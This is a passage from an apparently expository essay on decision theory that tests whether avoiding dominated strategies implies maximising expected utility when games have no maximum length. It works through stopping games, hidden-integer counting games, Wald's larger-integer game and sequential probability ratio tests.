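A second table can rule out endless postponement. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) studies the probability of reaching a target in games with finitely many states and no deadline. A probability of 1 everywhere always satisfies the equation, even if the target is out of reach, and the true probabilities are the smallest solution. To prove that a player can achieve at least a given probability, the paper adds a table of distances to the target, counting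 only actions that do not lower the claimed probability. Every state with a positive claimed probability must have a finite distance. In the task example, the unfinished task is one step from completion. Finishing reduces that distance to zero and waiting leaves it unchanged, so the table distinguishes the two actions, which the values alone do not.

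## Choosing when to stop, with no limit and few hidden states

A player with an unfinished task and no deadline can still do as well as possible, because finishing at any time is worth 1. But if the reward grows with every turn the player waits, there is no best turn to stop. Suppose nothing is hidden and the player can stop or wait on each turn. Stopping on turn *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, so the values are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Never stopping is worth 0.

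Every strategy is dominated, because stopping one turn later always gives a higher payoff, and never stopping gives a lower payoff than stopping on turn 2. Randomising doesn't help, since any lottery over stopping times has an expected payoff below 1, which the player can beat by stopping late enough. Avoiding dominated strategies therefore implies maximising expected utility only vacuously. The same is true when a player names a whole number and receives that many points, but in this game no payoff exceeds 1 and the player has only two options each turn.

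If the one run that never ends had a payoff of 1, never stopping would be the best strategy. Its payoff is 0, so a player who never stops gets nothing, even though continuing was an improvement at every finite step.

Capping the number of turns restores a best choice. If the game must end by turn *M*, the player should stop on turn *M*, for a payoff of 1 − 1/*M*. As *M* grows, this payoff approaches 1, but the strategy approaches never stopping.

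The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* covers conditions under which capped games can approximate an uncapped one. Essentially, the values of the capped games must approach the value of the uncapped game. They do here, because a player without a cap can get as close to 1 as they like. They would not if the player got 2 for never stopping. But no strategy in the uncapped game attains 1, because the player can only approach it.

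### Pollock's wine

In *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983), the philosopher John Pollock asked when the owner of a bottle of EverBetter Wine should drink it. A good wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes Pollock's paper.

One answer is to settle for a very good bottle. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker describes a genie who will grant any level of well-being, with no highest level. He reports that Pollock, Michael Slote, David Schmidtz and Bruce Langtry think someone in this situation can rationally pick some arbitrarily high level. Tucker does not count this as satisficing, a term he reserves for people who want only what is good enough. Someone facing the genie may want as much as possible and settle for less only because no option is best.

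In the stopping game, stopping on turn 100 is nearly the best strategy. It has a utility of 0.99, so no other strategy can do better by more than 0.01. But if the wine gains a full unit of utility every year, some later date is always better by a million units, so no date is nearly the best. The player ranks the dates the same way in both cases. Whether a choice can be nearly optimal therefore depends on the utilities, and a player who only ranks the outcomes can't say how much they give up by stopping.

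Someone who decides to drink the wine in ten years still has to drink it when the time comes. Peter Vallentyne (*Infinity in ethics*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) considers an agent who at each time *n* can either postpone or produce *n* units of value, after which nothing more is possible. Under a theory that requires the best option at each time, or almost the best, the agent must always postpone and so never produces anything. Under a theory that requires only a good enough result, the agent may stop once *n* is large enough. But the agent may also postpone then, since an even larger amount is still available, so an agent who always does what is permitted may still end up with nothing.

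Vallentyne thinks the only solution is probably to judge whole strategies. If 50 units are good enough, stopping at time 50 or later is permissible, but never stopping is not. He adds that this raises the question of whether an action's permissibility really depends on the consequences of following a rule rather than of the action itself.

Valdes's model treats complete strategies as the objects of choice, so it can represent this solution, but it doesn't explain why the player would carry the strategy out. An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to abandon a plan that was best at the start, but a plan to stop on turn 100 was never best, and on turn 100 the player can see that stopping on turn 101 would give a higher payoff. With bounded payoffs, a player could adopt the rule of stopping as soon as at most 0.01 remains to be gained. They would reach that point on turn 100 and could apply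 the rule without remembering any plan. The rule has to require stopping, though, because merely permitting it leads back to Vallentyne's problem.

A second answer is that every choice is irrational. Tucker attributes this view to Roy Sorensen, and the LessWrong post *The Number Choosing Game* argues for something similar in a game where the player names a number and receives that much utility. Whoever names a larger number is more rational, so for any agent there could be a more rational one, and no agent is perfectly rational. When a reader blamed this result on unbounded utility, the author changed the game so that the player must name a number below 100, and the same argument still applies.

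The follow-up paper, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, concludes that anyone who wants to assume a perfectly rational agent should first prove that the problems in question allow one. Having finitely many options with finite utilities is sufficient. It seems fair to ask the same of the coherence argument, since choosing a dominated strategy is no evidence of a defect in an agent when every available strategy is dominated.

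Many readers of the post gave a third answer, which was to reject the set-up. Some objected that the universe will end before anyone finishes saying a large enough number. The author agreed that in the real world there is a best compromise between speaking time and reward, but said the claim concerned only a hypothetical world in which speaking for longer has no downside. Another reader compared the game to linear programming, which looks for the highest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. Sometimes the correct output is that no highest value exists. The reader thought a rational agent should likewise mark the problem as unsolvable and move on. The author replied that the agent would still have to name a number.

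One reader argued that it is rational never to stop speaking, because continuing always looks better than stopping. Another replied with the example of a merchant who wants wine and can make unlimited money by trading wheat, but must give up the trading licence to buy any wine. The licence is worth more than any amount of wine, so a merchant who refuses every bad exchange will never get any wine.

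The post also describes a game of chance in which the player starts with 100 units of utility and can flip a fair coin any number of times. Each head triples the total, and a tail reduces it to zero. Every additional flip multiplies the expected utility by 1.5, so a plan to flip ten times is worth about 5,767 units, although it leaves the player with nothing in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Flipping forever is worth nothing. If the player evaluates plans by these odds, then for every plan, some other plan has higher expected utility. In Valdes's model, the hidden state includes the results of the flips, and the plan to stop after ten flips is undominated because it is the best possible plan if the coin lands heads ten times and then tails. It maximises expected utility under a prior that gives that sequence probability 1. The game therefore lacks a best stopping time because of the odds, not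 because every plan is dominated in Valdes's sense.

Pollock came to think that the problem extends well beyond unusual wine. *Against Optimality* describes an office robot that has to deliver a copy of a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first office is better than delivering it to the second. But delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better than only delivering it to the first, and delivering it to the first and then recharging is better still. The robot can keep reversing the comparison by adding unrelated useful steps, so a search for a plan with no better competitor fails. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock 2005) therefore treats decision-making as a process that never ends, rather than a search for an optimum. The wine is a problem even for complete strategies, but the robot's problem does not affect Valdes's player, whose strategies already cover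 everything the player will ever do and so leave no unrelated steps to add.

### The link with finitely many hidden states

In the stopping game, avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising expected utility only because every strategy is dominated, which leaves no possible counterexample. A game with several hidden states can have undominated strategies, and its length might then matter in a different way.

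In the stopping game, a player who can randomise can achieve any payoff from 0 up to, but not including, 1. This set of payoffs is not *closed*, because a closed set contains every point that its members approach. In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) use closedness to prove that every undominated procedure is a Bayes procedure when there are finitely many hidden states. They get closedness by assuming that the set of procedures is compact, which can fail when there is no limit on when the player may stop.

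The conclusion does not need this assumption. The classical proof needs only two convex sets that do not overlap, and in finitely many dimensions a hyperplane separates any such pair, closed or not. Randomisation makes the set of available payoff lists convex however many stopping times there are. So with finitely many hidden states, every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some prior, even if the game has no maximum length. (The payoffs must be finite, including the average payoff of every lottery.)

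Closedness matters for a different claim. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) notes that Bayes procedures need not form a complete class without it. For example, suppose the player can either take a prize that pays 2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, or play a stopping game that pays 0 in state 1 and 1 − 1/*n* in state 2 for stopping on turn *n*. Taking the prize is the only undominated strategy, and it maximises expected utility whenever the probability of state 2 is at most 2/3. But it does not dominate stopping on turn 10, which pays more in state 2. Stopping later dominates stopping on turn 10, but each later stopping time is itself dominated by a still later one, so none of them is Bayes. Therefore no Bayes strategy dominates stopping on turn 10.

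A player who gives state 2 a probability above 2/3 has no best strategy in this game. Stopping late enough is better than taking the prize, and stopping even later is always better still. This is consistent with the link, which requires every undominated strategy to be best under some prior but allows priors under which no strategy is best.

### A safe option that only certainty supports

Letting a game run without limit can also restrict which priors support an undominated strategy. Suppose there are two hidden states. On the first turn, the player can either start waiting or take a safe option that gives a payoff of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. A player who waits *n* turns and then stops gets 1 − 1/*n*² in state 1 and 1/*n* in state 2. Waiting forever gives 0 in both states.

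The safe option is undominated because it alone yields the full 1 in state 1. Any other strategy, including any lottery with some probability of waiting, does worse there.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of the two states. Compared with the safe option, waiting *n* turns loses 1/*n*² in state 1 and gains 1/*n* in state 2. The safe option is at least as good if *p*₂/*n* is at most *p*₁/*n*², which means that *p*₂/*p*₁ is at most 1/*n*.

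| Turns waited | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Highest *p*₂ at which the safe option is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 1/11 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1/101 |

With a cap of *M* turns, the safe option is optimal for any ratio *p*₂/*p*₁ up to 1/*M*. Without a cap, the ratio must be at most 1/*n* for every *n*, so *p*₂ must be 0. The safe option therefore maximises expected utility only for a player who is certain of state 1.

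That prior would equally support a dominated option, such as one that pays 1 in state 1 and −5 in state 2.

The cap matters because it leaves finitely many strategies, and the result of Cheng and Börgers then guarantees a positive prior. (At least some statisticians knew of this result, since Duanmu and colleagues cite a version of it from an older work of statistical decision theory.) In the earlier example of choosing an angle, there was no positive prior because a single turn had infinitely many options. Here each turn has at most two options, so the lack of a time limit must be what rules out a positive prior.

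This time the set of available payoff lists is closed, so the problem has another cause. As *n* grows, the payoff lists from waiting approach (1, 0), which is in the set because it is the safe option's payoff list.

No positive prior supports the safe option, but some positive priors support strategies with almost the same payoffs. If *p*₂ is 0.01, the best strategy is to wait 198 turns, which beats the safe option by about 0.000025. As *p*₂ shrinks towards 0, the best strategy's waiting time grows without limit and its payoffs approach (1, 0). Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that this kind of approximation is always possible when the set of payoff lists is compact and convex. *Existence and Density Theorems of Henig Global Proper Efficient Points* (2024) proves a similar result for more general spaces.

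An infinitesimal probability can support the safe option exactly, because an infinitesimal ratio *p*₂/*p*₁ is below 1/*n* for every ordinary whole number *n*. Duanmu and colleagues prove that any undominated strategy has a supporting prior of this kind, positive on every state, provided the set of strategies is convex, even if it is not closed. With finitely many states, rounding the infinitesimal parts of the prior to zero leaves an ordinary prior that still supports the strategy. This gives a second proof of the link for games of any length.

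The calculation held the player's utilities fixed, but the link allows any utility function that preserves the ranking of the outcomes. Suppose a payoff of *x* has a utility of 1 − √(1 − *x*), which still rises from 0 to 1 with *x*. Waiting *n* turns then gives a utility of 1 − 1/*n* in state 1 and at most 1/*n* in state 2. These add up to at most 1, the safe option's total, so if the two states are equally likely, the safe option is at least as good as waiting any number of turns.

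More generally, the explicit construction for ranked outcomes gives every hidden state positive probability, works for any number of strategies and needs no randomisation. Unlimited length therefore rules out positive priors only for a player whose utilities are already fixed, for example by their choices between lotteries with known odds. It can also leave a player with no best choice. But if there are finitely many hidden states and the player has complete preferences that numbers can represent, every undominated strategy maximises expected utility under some prior and utility function, however long the game.

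## Guessing against a hidden integer with no limit on turns

The counterexample in *Let's look for coherence theorems* has infinitely many hidden states, one for each whole number *k* from 0 upwards. On the first turn, the player can pass, for an outcome of 0, or play. A player who plays starts with a count of 0 and, on each later turn, either adds one to the count or stops. The outcome is −1 if the final count equals *k* and +1 if it is any other number. Never stopping has the same outcome as stopping at 0. The player learns nothing about *k* during the game, so every strategy amounts to either passing or playing and stopping at some number *n* chosen in advance.

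The player prefers winning to passing and passing to losing, but nothing limits how strong these preferences are. Valdes suggests that losing might mean losing everything and dying, while winning might mean getting a cookie.

### Why no prior supports passing

Passing is undominated, because a player who stops at *n* does worse than one who passes if *k* = *n*.

To see whether passing maximises expected utility, let *G* > 0 be the utility gained by winning instead of passing, and *L* > 0 the utility lost by losing instead of passing. If the prior gives the number *n* probability P(*n*), the expected utility of stopping at *n* minus that of passing is (1 − P(*n*))*G* − P(*n*)*L*. Stopping therefore has higher expected utility than passing whenever P(*n*) is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

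Some number is always that improbable, because infinitely many probabilities above a fixed positive level would add up to more than 1. For example, if *L* = 99 and *G* = 1, the player needs a number with a probability below 1/100. The probabilities of the 101 numbers from 0 to 100 add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/101. Stopping at that number is better than passing by at least 1/101. If losing were a billion times as bad as winning is good, the player would have to search through slightly more than a billion numbers.

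So passing does not maximise expected utility under any prior and utility function. Every other strategy does so under some prior, since stopping at *n* is optimal for a player who is certain that *k* is not *n*. But under a prior that gives every number a positive probability, no strategy is best, because there is always a less probable number to stop at.

### The effect of a cap

Suppose the count cannot exceed *M*, so it has *M* + 1 possible values. Passing is optimal if each value has a probability of at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). This is possible only if (*M* + 1)*G* ≤ *G* + *L*, which simplifies to *L* ≥ *M*·*G*. When that holds, a uniform prior makes passing optimal.

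With *L* = 9 and *G* = 1, the cap can be at most 9, which allows ten numbers. If they are equally likely, stopping at any of them wins 1 with probability 9/10 and loses 9 with probability 1/10, which averages 0, the same as passing. With an eleventh number, at least one number would have a probability of at most 1/11, and stopping there would win at least 10/11 − 9/11 = 1/11 on average.

For a player who only ranks the outcomes, passing maximises expected utility under any cap, because *L* can be *M* times *G*. But the ratio *L*/*G* has to grow with the cap, and without a cap it would have to exceed every whole number, which is impossible for ordinary utilities. The explicit construction for ranked outcomes, which sets *L*/*G* to 1/ε, fails for the same reason.

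### Naming the number in one turn

As Valdes noticed, the player could name a number on the first turn instead of counting, and the same proof would apply. Counting replaces one turn that has infinitely many options with an unlimited number of turns that have two options each.

A more efficient code would shorten the game but not give it a maximum length. A player who spelled out the number in binary could name a thousand in about ten turns. But with finitely many options on each turn and a fixed maximum number of turns, the player could name only finitely many numbers.

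The game has infinitely many strategies and infinitely many hidden states, whether it takes one turn or many. If a player ranks all the outcomes and numbers can represent the ranking, any counterexample must have both, because we can prove that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising expected utility when either the strategies or the hidden states are finite in number.

### The run that never ends

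Valdes describes the game as finite but unbounded. Whether every run really does end depends on what happens to a player who never stops.

Kőnig's lemma shows that the rules have to cover endless play. According to the lemma, any tree with infinitely many nodes and finitely many branches at each node contains an endless path. In the counting game, the nodes are the positions the player can reach. There are infinitely many, with two options at each, and the endless path is to keep adding one.

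*Unbeatable Strategies* explains that Kőnig presented the lemma in a paper that filled a gap in an argument by Ernst Zermelo. Zermelo had asked whether a player who can force a win can always do so within some fixed number of moves. They can if the opponent has finitely many options on every move. A board game in the notes shows why this condition matters. Two players take turns moving a chip forward, and the first player who cannot move loses. After the opening move, the second player chooses one of infinitely many corridors. Every corridor ends after a move by the first player, so the first player always wins, but the second can make the game as long as they like by choosing a longer corridor.

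Whether the counting game is a counterexample depends on how an endless run is counted. If never stopping always won, it would dominate passing and be the best strategy under every prior. The game counts an endless run as 0, a choice Valdes calls arbitrary. Under this rule, never stopping loses if *k* = 0, which is enough to keep passing undominated. The game would also remain a counterexample if never stopping always lost.

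The same rule makes the game unbounded rather than strictly finite. If *k* is 1 or more, a player whose count has passed *k* is certain to win, so the run is effectively over. The outcome can stay open forever only if *k* = 0, because a player who has started counting then wins if and only if they eventually stop.

No bet of this type can be a counterexample if the outcome is always settled after finitely many turns. Suppose a player who observes nothing can pass on the first turn or start a bet that always ends in a win or a loss, with finitely many options on each turn, and that passing is undominated. Then every way of playing the bet, including every endless one, loses in some hidden state, and this loss becomes certain after finitely many turns. If we cut each path in the tree of choices where such a loss becomes certain, no endless path remains, so the remaining tree is finite by Kőnig's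 lemma. It therefore has finitely many cut points, and we can choose one losing state for each.

This gives a finite set of hidden states such that every way of playing loses in at least one of them. If there are *N* states in the set, each with probability 1/*N*, the chance of losing is always at least 1/*N*, so passing is optimal if *L* is at least (*N* − 1)·*G*.

### When the player can randomise

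Unlike Valdes's players, a player who can randomise, has fixed utilities and values a lottery at its average has a strategy that dominates passing.

Suppose again that *L* = 99 and *G* = 1, and that passing has a utility of 0. The player picks one of 1,000 numbers at random, with equal probability. If *k* is one of them, the chance of a match is 1/1,000, so the average utility is 0.999 − 0.001 × 99 = 0.9. If *k* is not one of them, the player is certain to win and gets a utility of 1. The lottery therefore has an average utility of at least 0.9 whatever *k* is.

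The player can also randomise while counting, by stopping with probability 1/1,000 on each turn. Each number then has at most a 1/1,000 chance of being the final count, so this strategy is also worth at least 0.9 in every state.

*The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games* (Holzman, 2025) describes an equivalent two-player game, an infinite version of matching pennies. Each player chooses a positive integer. The first player wins if the numbers match, and the second wins if they differ. The second player can make the chance of a match as small as they like by choosing at random from more numbers, but cannot reduce it to zero.

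The size of the lottery a player needs depends on their utilities. An even choice among *N* numbers dominates passing if *N* is at least 1 + *L*/*G*, which is 100 in this example. So no single lottery is better than passing for everyone who ranks the outcomes this way, because for any given lottery, someone could dislike losing enough to refuse it.

If the player only ranks the outcomes, passing is undominated even when the player can randomise. The hidden state then includes the result of the random draw, as in the coin-flip example for a single decision, and a player who randomises loses in every state where the draw gives *k*. The rest of the proof is unchanged, because some number still has a low enough probability of being *k*. So the counterexample works for players who cannot randomise and for players who only rank the outcomes, but not for players who can randomise and have fixed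 utilities.

The reader of *Let's look for coherence theorems* who blamed the definition of dominance also described passing as what someone would do to make the worst case as good as possible. If averages count, such a person should randomise instead.

### Stopping late enough

A small change to the rules produces a stronger counterexample. The player can still pass or start counting, but now wins by stopping at *k* or any later number. A player who stops before *k*, or never stops, loses. Counting carries no penalty, unlike gathering observations in many statistical tests.

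| Strategy | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Larger *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stop at 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stop at 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Never stop | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Stopping at any number is dominated by stopping one turn later, which also wins if *k* is the next number. Never stopping is dominated by every other strategy. Passing is the only undominated strategy, since every way of playing loses for some *k* and so cannot dominate it.

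Randomising does not change this. Playing is better than passing only if the chance of winning is above *L*/(*G* + *L*), the break-even chance. Under any lottery over stopping times, the chance of stopping at *k* or later approaches zero as *k* increases, so it is below the break-even chance for every large enough *k*. For example, a player who stops with a probability of 1/1,000 on each turn has a chance of 0.999ᵏ of getting as far as *k*. This falls below one half at *k* = 693, so if *L* = *G*, this lottery is worse than passing for every *k* ≥ 693. So no lottery dominates passing, even one that includes some chance of passing.

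But no ordinary prior supports passing either. As *n* increases, the probability that *k* is at most *n* approaches 1, so it eventually exceeds the break-even chance. Suppose the prior gives 0 a probability of 1/2, 1 a probability of 1/4, and so on. With *L* = 99 and *G* = 1, the break-even chance is 0.99. A player who stops at 6 wins with probability 127/128 and has an expected advantage over passing of (127 − 99)/128, or about 0.22.

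In this game, avoiding dominated strategies is incompatible with maximising expected utility. The only undominated strategy is passing, which does not maximise expected utility under any prior. Some other strategies do, such as stopping at 10 for someone who is certain that *k* is at most 10, but they are all dominated.

Now suppose the player must stop by *M*, while *k* can still be any whole number. Passing is optimal whenever the probability that *k* is above *M* is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 1/100 in the example. The prior can put this probability on *M* + 1, which is 11 if *M* is 10. The utilities can stay the same however high the cap is, whereas the original game requires a larger loss for each higher cap.

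Without a limit on turns, the prior would need to put a probability of 1/100 above every whole number, but no integer is that large. Less standard kinds of probability avoid this difficulty. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) discusses lotteries that give every integer a probability of zero and beat any number an opponent can name.

### Wald's game of the larger integer

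If someone else chooses *k* and wants the player to lose, this becomes a contest to name the larger integer. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe trace that game, in *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026), to the end of the first section of Wald's *Generalization of a theorem by v. Neumann concerning zero sum two person games* (1945). So Wald, who proved the complete class theorem, had also described a game in which avoiding dominated strategies can fail to imply maximising expected utility. Capraro and Scarsini call the game the best-known example with countably many options and no equilibrium in *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (2012).

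Wald was generalising John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a finite game where one player wins and the other loses, suppose the first player must commit to a lottery over their options, and the second player sees the lottery before replying. The first player can then guarantee some highest chance of winning. If the second player has to commit first instead, the first player's chance of winning is the same, provided both play as well as possible.

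In the larger-integer game, the order in which the players commit makes the largest possible difference. Holzman counts a tie as a win for the first player, which gives the wins and losses in the table above. Whichever player commits to a lottery, the other can reply with a number large enough to win almost certainly. So the first player cannot guarantee any positive chance of winning, but can get a chance as close to 1 as they like against any lottery the second player commits to.

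These two cases correspond to the two standards for the player who can pass. To dominate passing, a lottery must give at least the break-even chance of winning in every hidden state, as if an opponent chose the state after seeing the lottery. A prior is like a lottery that the opponent commits to first, and it supports passing only if no strategy has more than the break-even chance of winning against it. If the two orders give different chances of winning, passing is a counterexample for any break-even chance strictly between them. In Wald's game, these chances are 0 and 1, so passing is a counterexample for all positive values of *G* and *L*.

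When the order makes no difference, a counterexample could arise only if the break-even chance exactly equals the common result, and it is uncertain whether one does. If the break-even chance is lower, some lottery dominates passing, and if it is higher, some prior supports passing.

Holzman proves that the two orders give the same result unless the game contains a copy of the larger-integer game. A copy consists of an endless list of options and an endless list of hidden states, arranged so that each option wins in the states up to its own position and loses in all later ones. Holzman's result strengthens a theorem by Steve Hanneke, Roi Livni and Shay Moran, which also needed a restriction on the game's complexity. So, apart from the case of exact equality, if a player has fixed utilities and can randomise, passing up a win-or-lose bet can be a counterexample only if the bet contains a copy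 of Wald's game.

An easy way to rule out a copy in a bet is to count the states in which each option loses. Every option in a copy loses in infinitely many states, so a bet cannot contain a copy if each of its options loses in only finitely many. In the original counting game, each number loses in only one state, which fits the finding that randomising defeats that counterexample.

Holzman also observes that if the first player could choose infinity, the game would meet a condition that makes the two orders agree. In the stopping game, if never stopping always won, it would be equivalent to choosing infinity. It would then dominate passing, as choosing infinity would in the original game.

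The compactness assumptions in statistical theorems exclude games like this, because strategies that stop later and later do not approach any strategy that wins for every *k*.

### A game in which every run ends

Both counting games depend on an endless run that does not always win. The link between avoiding dominated strategies and maximising expected utility can fail even when the player has finitely many options on each turn and the outcome is always settled in the end, if the safe strategy is to keep refusing bets instead of passing once at the start.

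Suppose there is an endless series of batches of tickets. The first batch has one ticket, the second has two, the third has six, and in general batch *i* has *i* times as many tickets as the batch before it. Exactly one ticket in the whole series is marked, and the hidden state is which ticket that is.

The host opens the batches in order, and the game ends when the marked ticket appears. Before each batch is opened, the player may bet by picking a ticket from it, but may bet only once. If the player picks the marked ticket, the outcome is +1. If the marked ticket is in a later batch, the player must also pick a ticket from the next batch, and the outcome is −1 if that ticket is the marked one. In all other cases, the outcome is 0.

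Every run ends, because the marked ticket is in some definite batch, but there is no maximum length. This is consistent with Kőnig's lemma because the game tree does contain an infinite path, in which the host opens batches forever, but no hidden state produces that path.

Never betting gives 0 in every state. Every other strategy picks a ticket *x* from one batch and commits to a ticket *y* from the next. It does better than never betting if *x* is marked and worse if *y* is marked, so never betting is undominated.

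If never betting maximised expected utility, P(*y*)·*L* would have to be at least P(*x*)·*G* for every such pair. Suppose *L* = 10 and *G* = 1, and some ticket has a positive probability *p*. Every ticket in the next batch must then have probability at least *p*/10, every ticket in the batch after that at least *p*/100, and so on. This minimum falls tenfold with each batch, but from batch 11 onwards the number of tickets grows at least elevenfold, so the minimum total probability of a batch eventually exceeds 1, which is impossible. The same happens for any other *L* and *G*, because the factor by which the batches grow eventually exceeds *L*/*G*.

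If *L* is at least as large as *G*, randomising does not help either. Suppose a lottery over strategies bets on batch *i* with probability *q*ᵢ. Summed over the tickets in batch *i* + 1, its average gains are *q*ᵢ₊₁·*G* and its average losses are *q*ᵢ·*L*. If the lottery dominated never betting, its gains would have to at least equal its losses in every batch, so *q*ᵢ₊₁ would have to be at least as large as *q*ᵢ. If any of these probabilities were positive, all the later ones would be at least as large, and their sum would exceed 1.

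So Valdes was right that avoiding dominated strategies does not imply maximising expected utility in finite but unbounded games, although the original counting game is not strictly one of these. The implication can fail even when every turn has finitely many options, every run ends, and preferences are complete. For suitable utilities, it can also fail when randomising is allowed.

### Would a richer environment help?

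A reader of *Let's look for coherence theorems* expected richer environments to favour expected-utility maximisers and guessed that counterexamples would stop working there. Valdes was not sure what a richer environment would be, and could think only of continuous time, which is unusual for games. Valdes added that anyone can make a game more complex with rules that hardly matter, so requiring a minimum level of complexity would not exclude counterexamples.

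The reader explained that they had meant fewer restrictions on what could happen, not more rules. Where anything is possible, they thought an expected-utility maximiser would find ways to gain more, and an opponent would find ways around any simple scheme for avoiding exploitation. They added that the player's preferences must be simple compared with the world, because almost any strategy is undominated if a player can leave enough outcomes unranked.

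The reader imagined an agent that earns energy at each moment and cannot compare energy earned at different times. It could avoid domination by earning a lot at one moment and little at all the others. The reader thought such a strategy would be possible but hard to write, and harder still if more outcomes were comparable. Valdes expected games like this to still have undominated strategies that did not maximise any weighted sum of the energy earned.

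Valdes's main reply was that the preferences in the counting game are already very simple, and that the rules could become much more complex without changing those preferences. This answers the reader's condition well, since the game has only three outcomes, all ranked.

Some extra options can remove the counterexample, but others only replace it with another. Suppose the original counting game also offered a sure prize better than passing but worse than winning. The prize would dominate passing. But taking the prize would itself be undominated, because every number loses in some state. It would also not maximise expected utility under any prior, because some number is always improbable enough to be a better choice. The same would be true of any larger prize that was still worse than winning.

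## Statistical tests in which every observation has a price

In the counting games, a player can keep counting for as long as they like without penalty. Statisticians had already studied games with no maximum length in which every extra turn costs something. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald recounts that his first general paper on complete classes dealt with experiments whose size is fixed in advance, and his next two with experiments that can continue for any number of stages. The complete class theorem therefore applied to some games of unlimited length within a few years of its first proof.

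In *sequential testing*, an experimenter makes one observation at a time and, after each, either stops and chooses between the hypotheses or pays for another observation. The theory dates mainly from the Second World War, although inspectors and survey designers had long worked in stages. P. C. Mahalanobis, for example, ran several preliminary censuses of the jute crop in Bengal and used them to design a large one. The wartime theory set no upper limit on the number of observations.

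The experimenter's loss is the price of the observations, plus the cost of a wrong decision if they make one. A test's risk in a given hidden state is again its expected loss over the possible observations in that state.

### A test of two hypotheses

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, and the experimenter must decide which. A wrong decision costs 1 and each flip costs 0.01. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them, so only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, four more heads than tails make the odds 16 to 1 that the coin favours heads.

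A *sequential probability ratio test* tracks how much more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio reaches an upper or a lower limit. Here, the experimenter stops when heads or tails leads by a chosen number *k*, and decides in favour of the leader. The odds that this decision is correct are then 2ᵏ to 1, so the chance of an error is 1/(2ᵏ + 1).

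The average number of flips follows from the average final lead. If the coin favours heads, each flip adds an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to the lead of heads. For *k* = 4, the final lead is 4 with probability 16/17 and −4 with probability 1/17, so its average is 3.53. The test therefore takes an average of 3 × 3.53 = 10.6 flips. By symmetry, these figures are the same for a coin that favours tails.

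| Lead required | Chance of error | Average number of flips | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess at random) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 1.0 | 0.343 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 3.6 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 7.0 | 0.181 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 10.6 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 14.1 | 0.171 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 17.4 | 0.190 |

Waiting for a lead of four has the lowest expected loss in both states, so it dominates the other tests in the table. It also maximises expected utility for someone who starts with equal probabilities.

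This test has no maximum length, because if heads and tails alternate, neither ever leads by more than one. It still stops with probability one. If the coin favours heads, seven heads in a row are enough to end the test from any point, and the chance of that is (2/3)⁷, or about 6%. Every block of seven flips has at least this chance of ending the test, so the chance that the test is still running approaches zero as the number of blocks grows. The chance that it lasts more than 100 flips is about 1.4 in a million.

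An experimenter who fixed the number of flips in advance and followed the majority would need 21 flips to match the sequential test's chance of error, about twice as many as that test needs on average. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with equal or lower chances of error needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

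### Why the best test has two limits

*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) characterises the best strategy for a general problem of this kind, and solves the problem explicitly when there are two possible actions and every observation has the same price. With two hypotheses, the best strategy is a sequential probability ratio test, which follows from a geometric argument.

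Suppose that, under two different priors, the best strategy is to declare immediately that the coin favours heads. Its advantage over any other strategy is the average of its advantages in the two states, weighted by their probabilities. This average is not negative under either prior, so it is not negative under any prior between them. The probabilities at which the experimenter should declare for heads therefore form an interval, which includes certainty that the coin favours heads. The same reasoning applies to tails, and between the two intervals the experimenter should keep flipping. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, prove the corresponding result for much more general problems, including some with infinitely many possible decisions.

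In the example, the experimenter should stop once the odds reach 16 to 1 either way. Someone who starts out thinking the coin is four times as likely to favour heads as tails should therefore stop when heads leads by two or tails leads by six.

Wald concludes that the sequential probability ratio tests for two hypotheses form a complete class. Some of these tests are dominated, such as waiting for a lead of six at this price per observation.

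With only two hidden states, the classical proof shows that every undominated test maximises expected utility for some prior, however long the test can last. Because every observation has a price, two further results hold that could fail in the earlier stopping games. Every prior has a best test, and any test that is best under no prior is dominated by one that is best under some prior.

### How a price limits long runs

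Suppose that an error adds at most 1 to a test's loss, that each observation adds *c*, and that the test's expected loss in some state is at most 1. Observations contribute *c* times their average number to that expected loss, so the test makes at most 1/*c* observations on average in that state. The chance that it makes *n* or more is therefore at most 1/(*cn*), since otherwise those runs alone would raise the average above 1/*c*.

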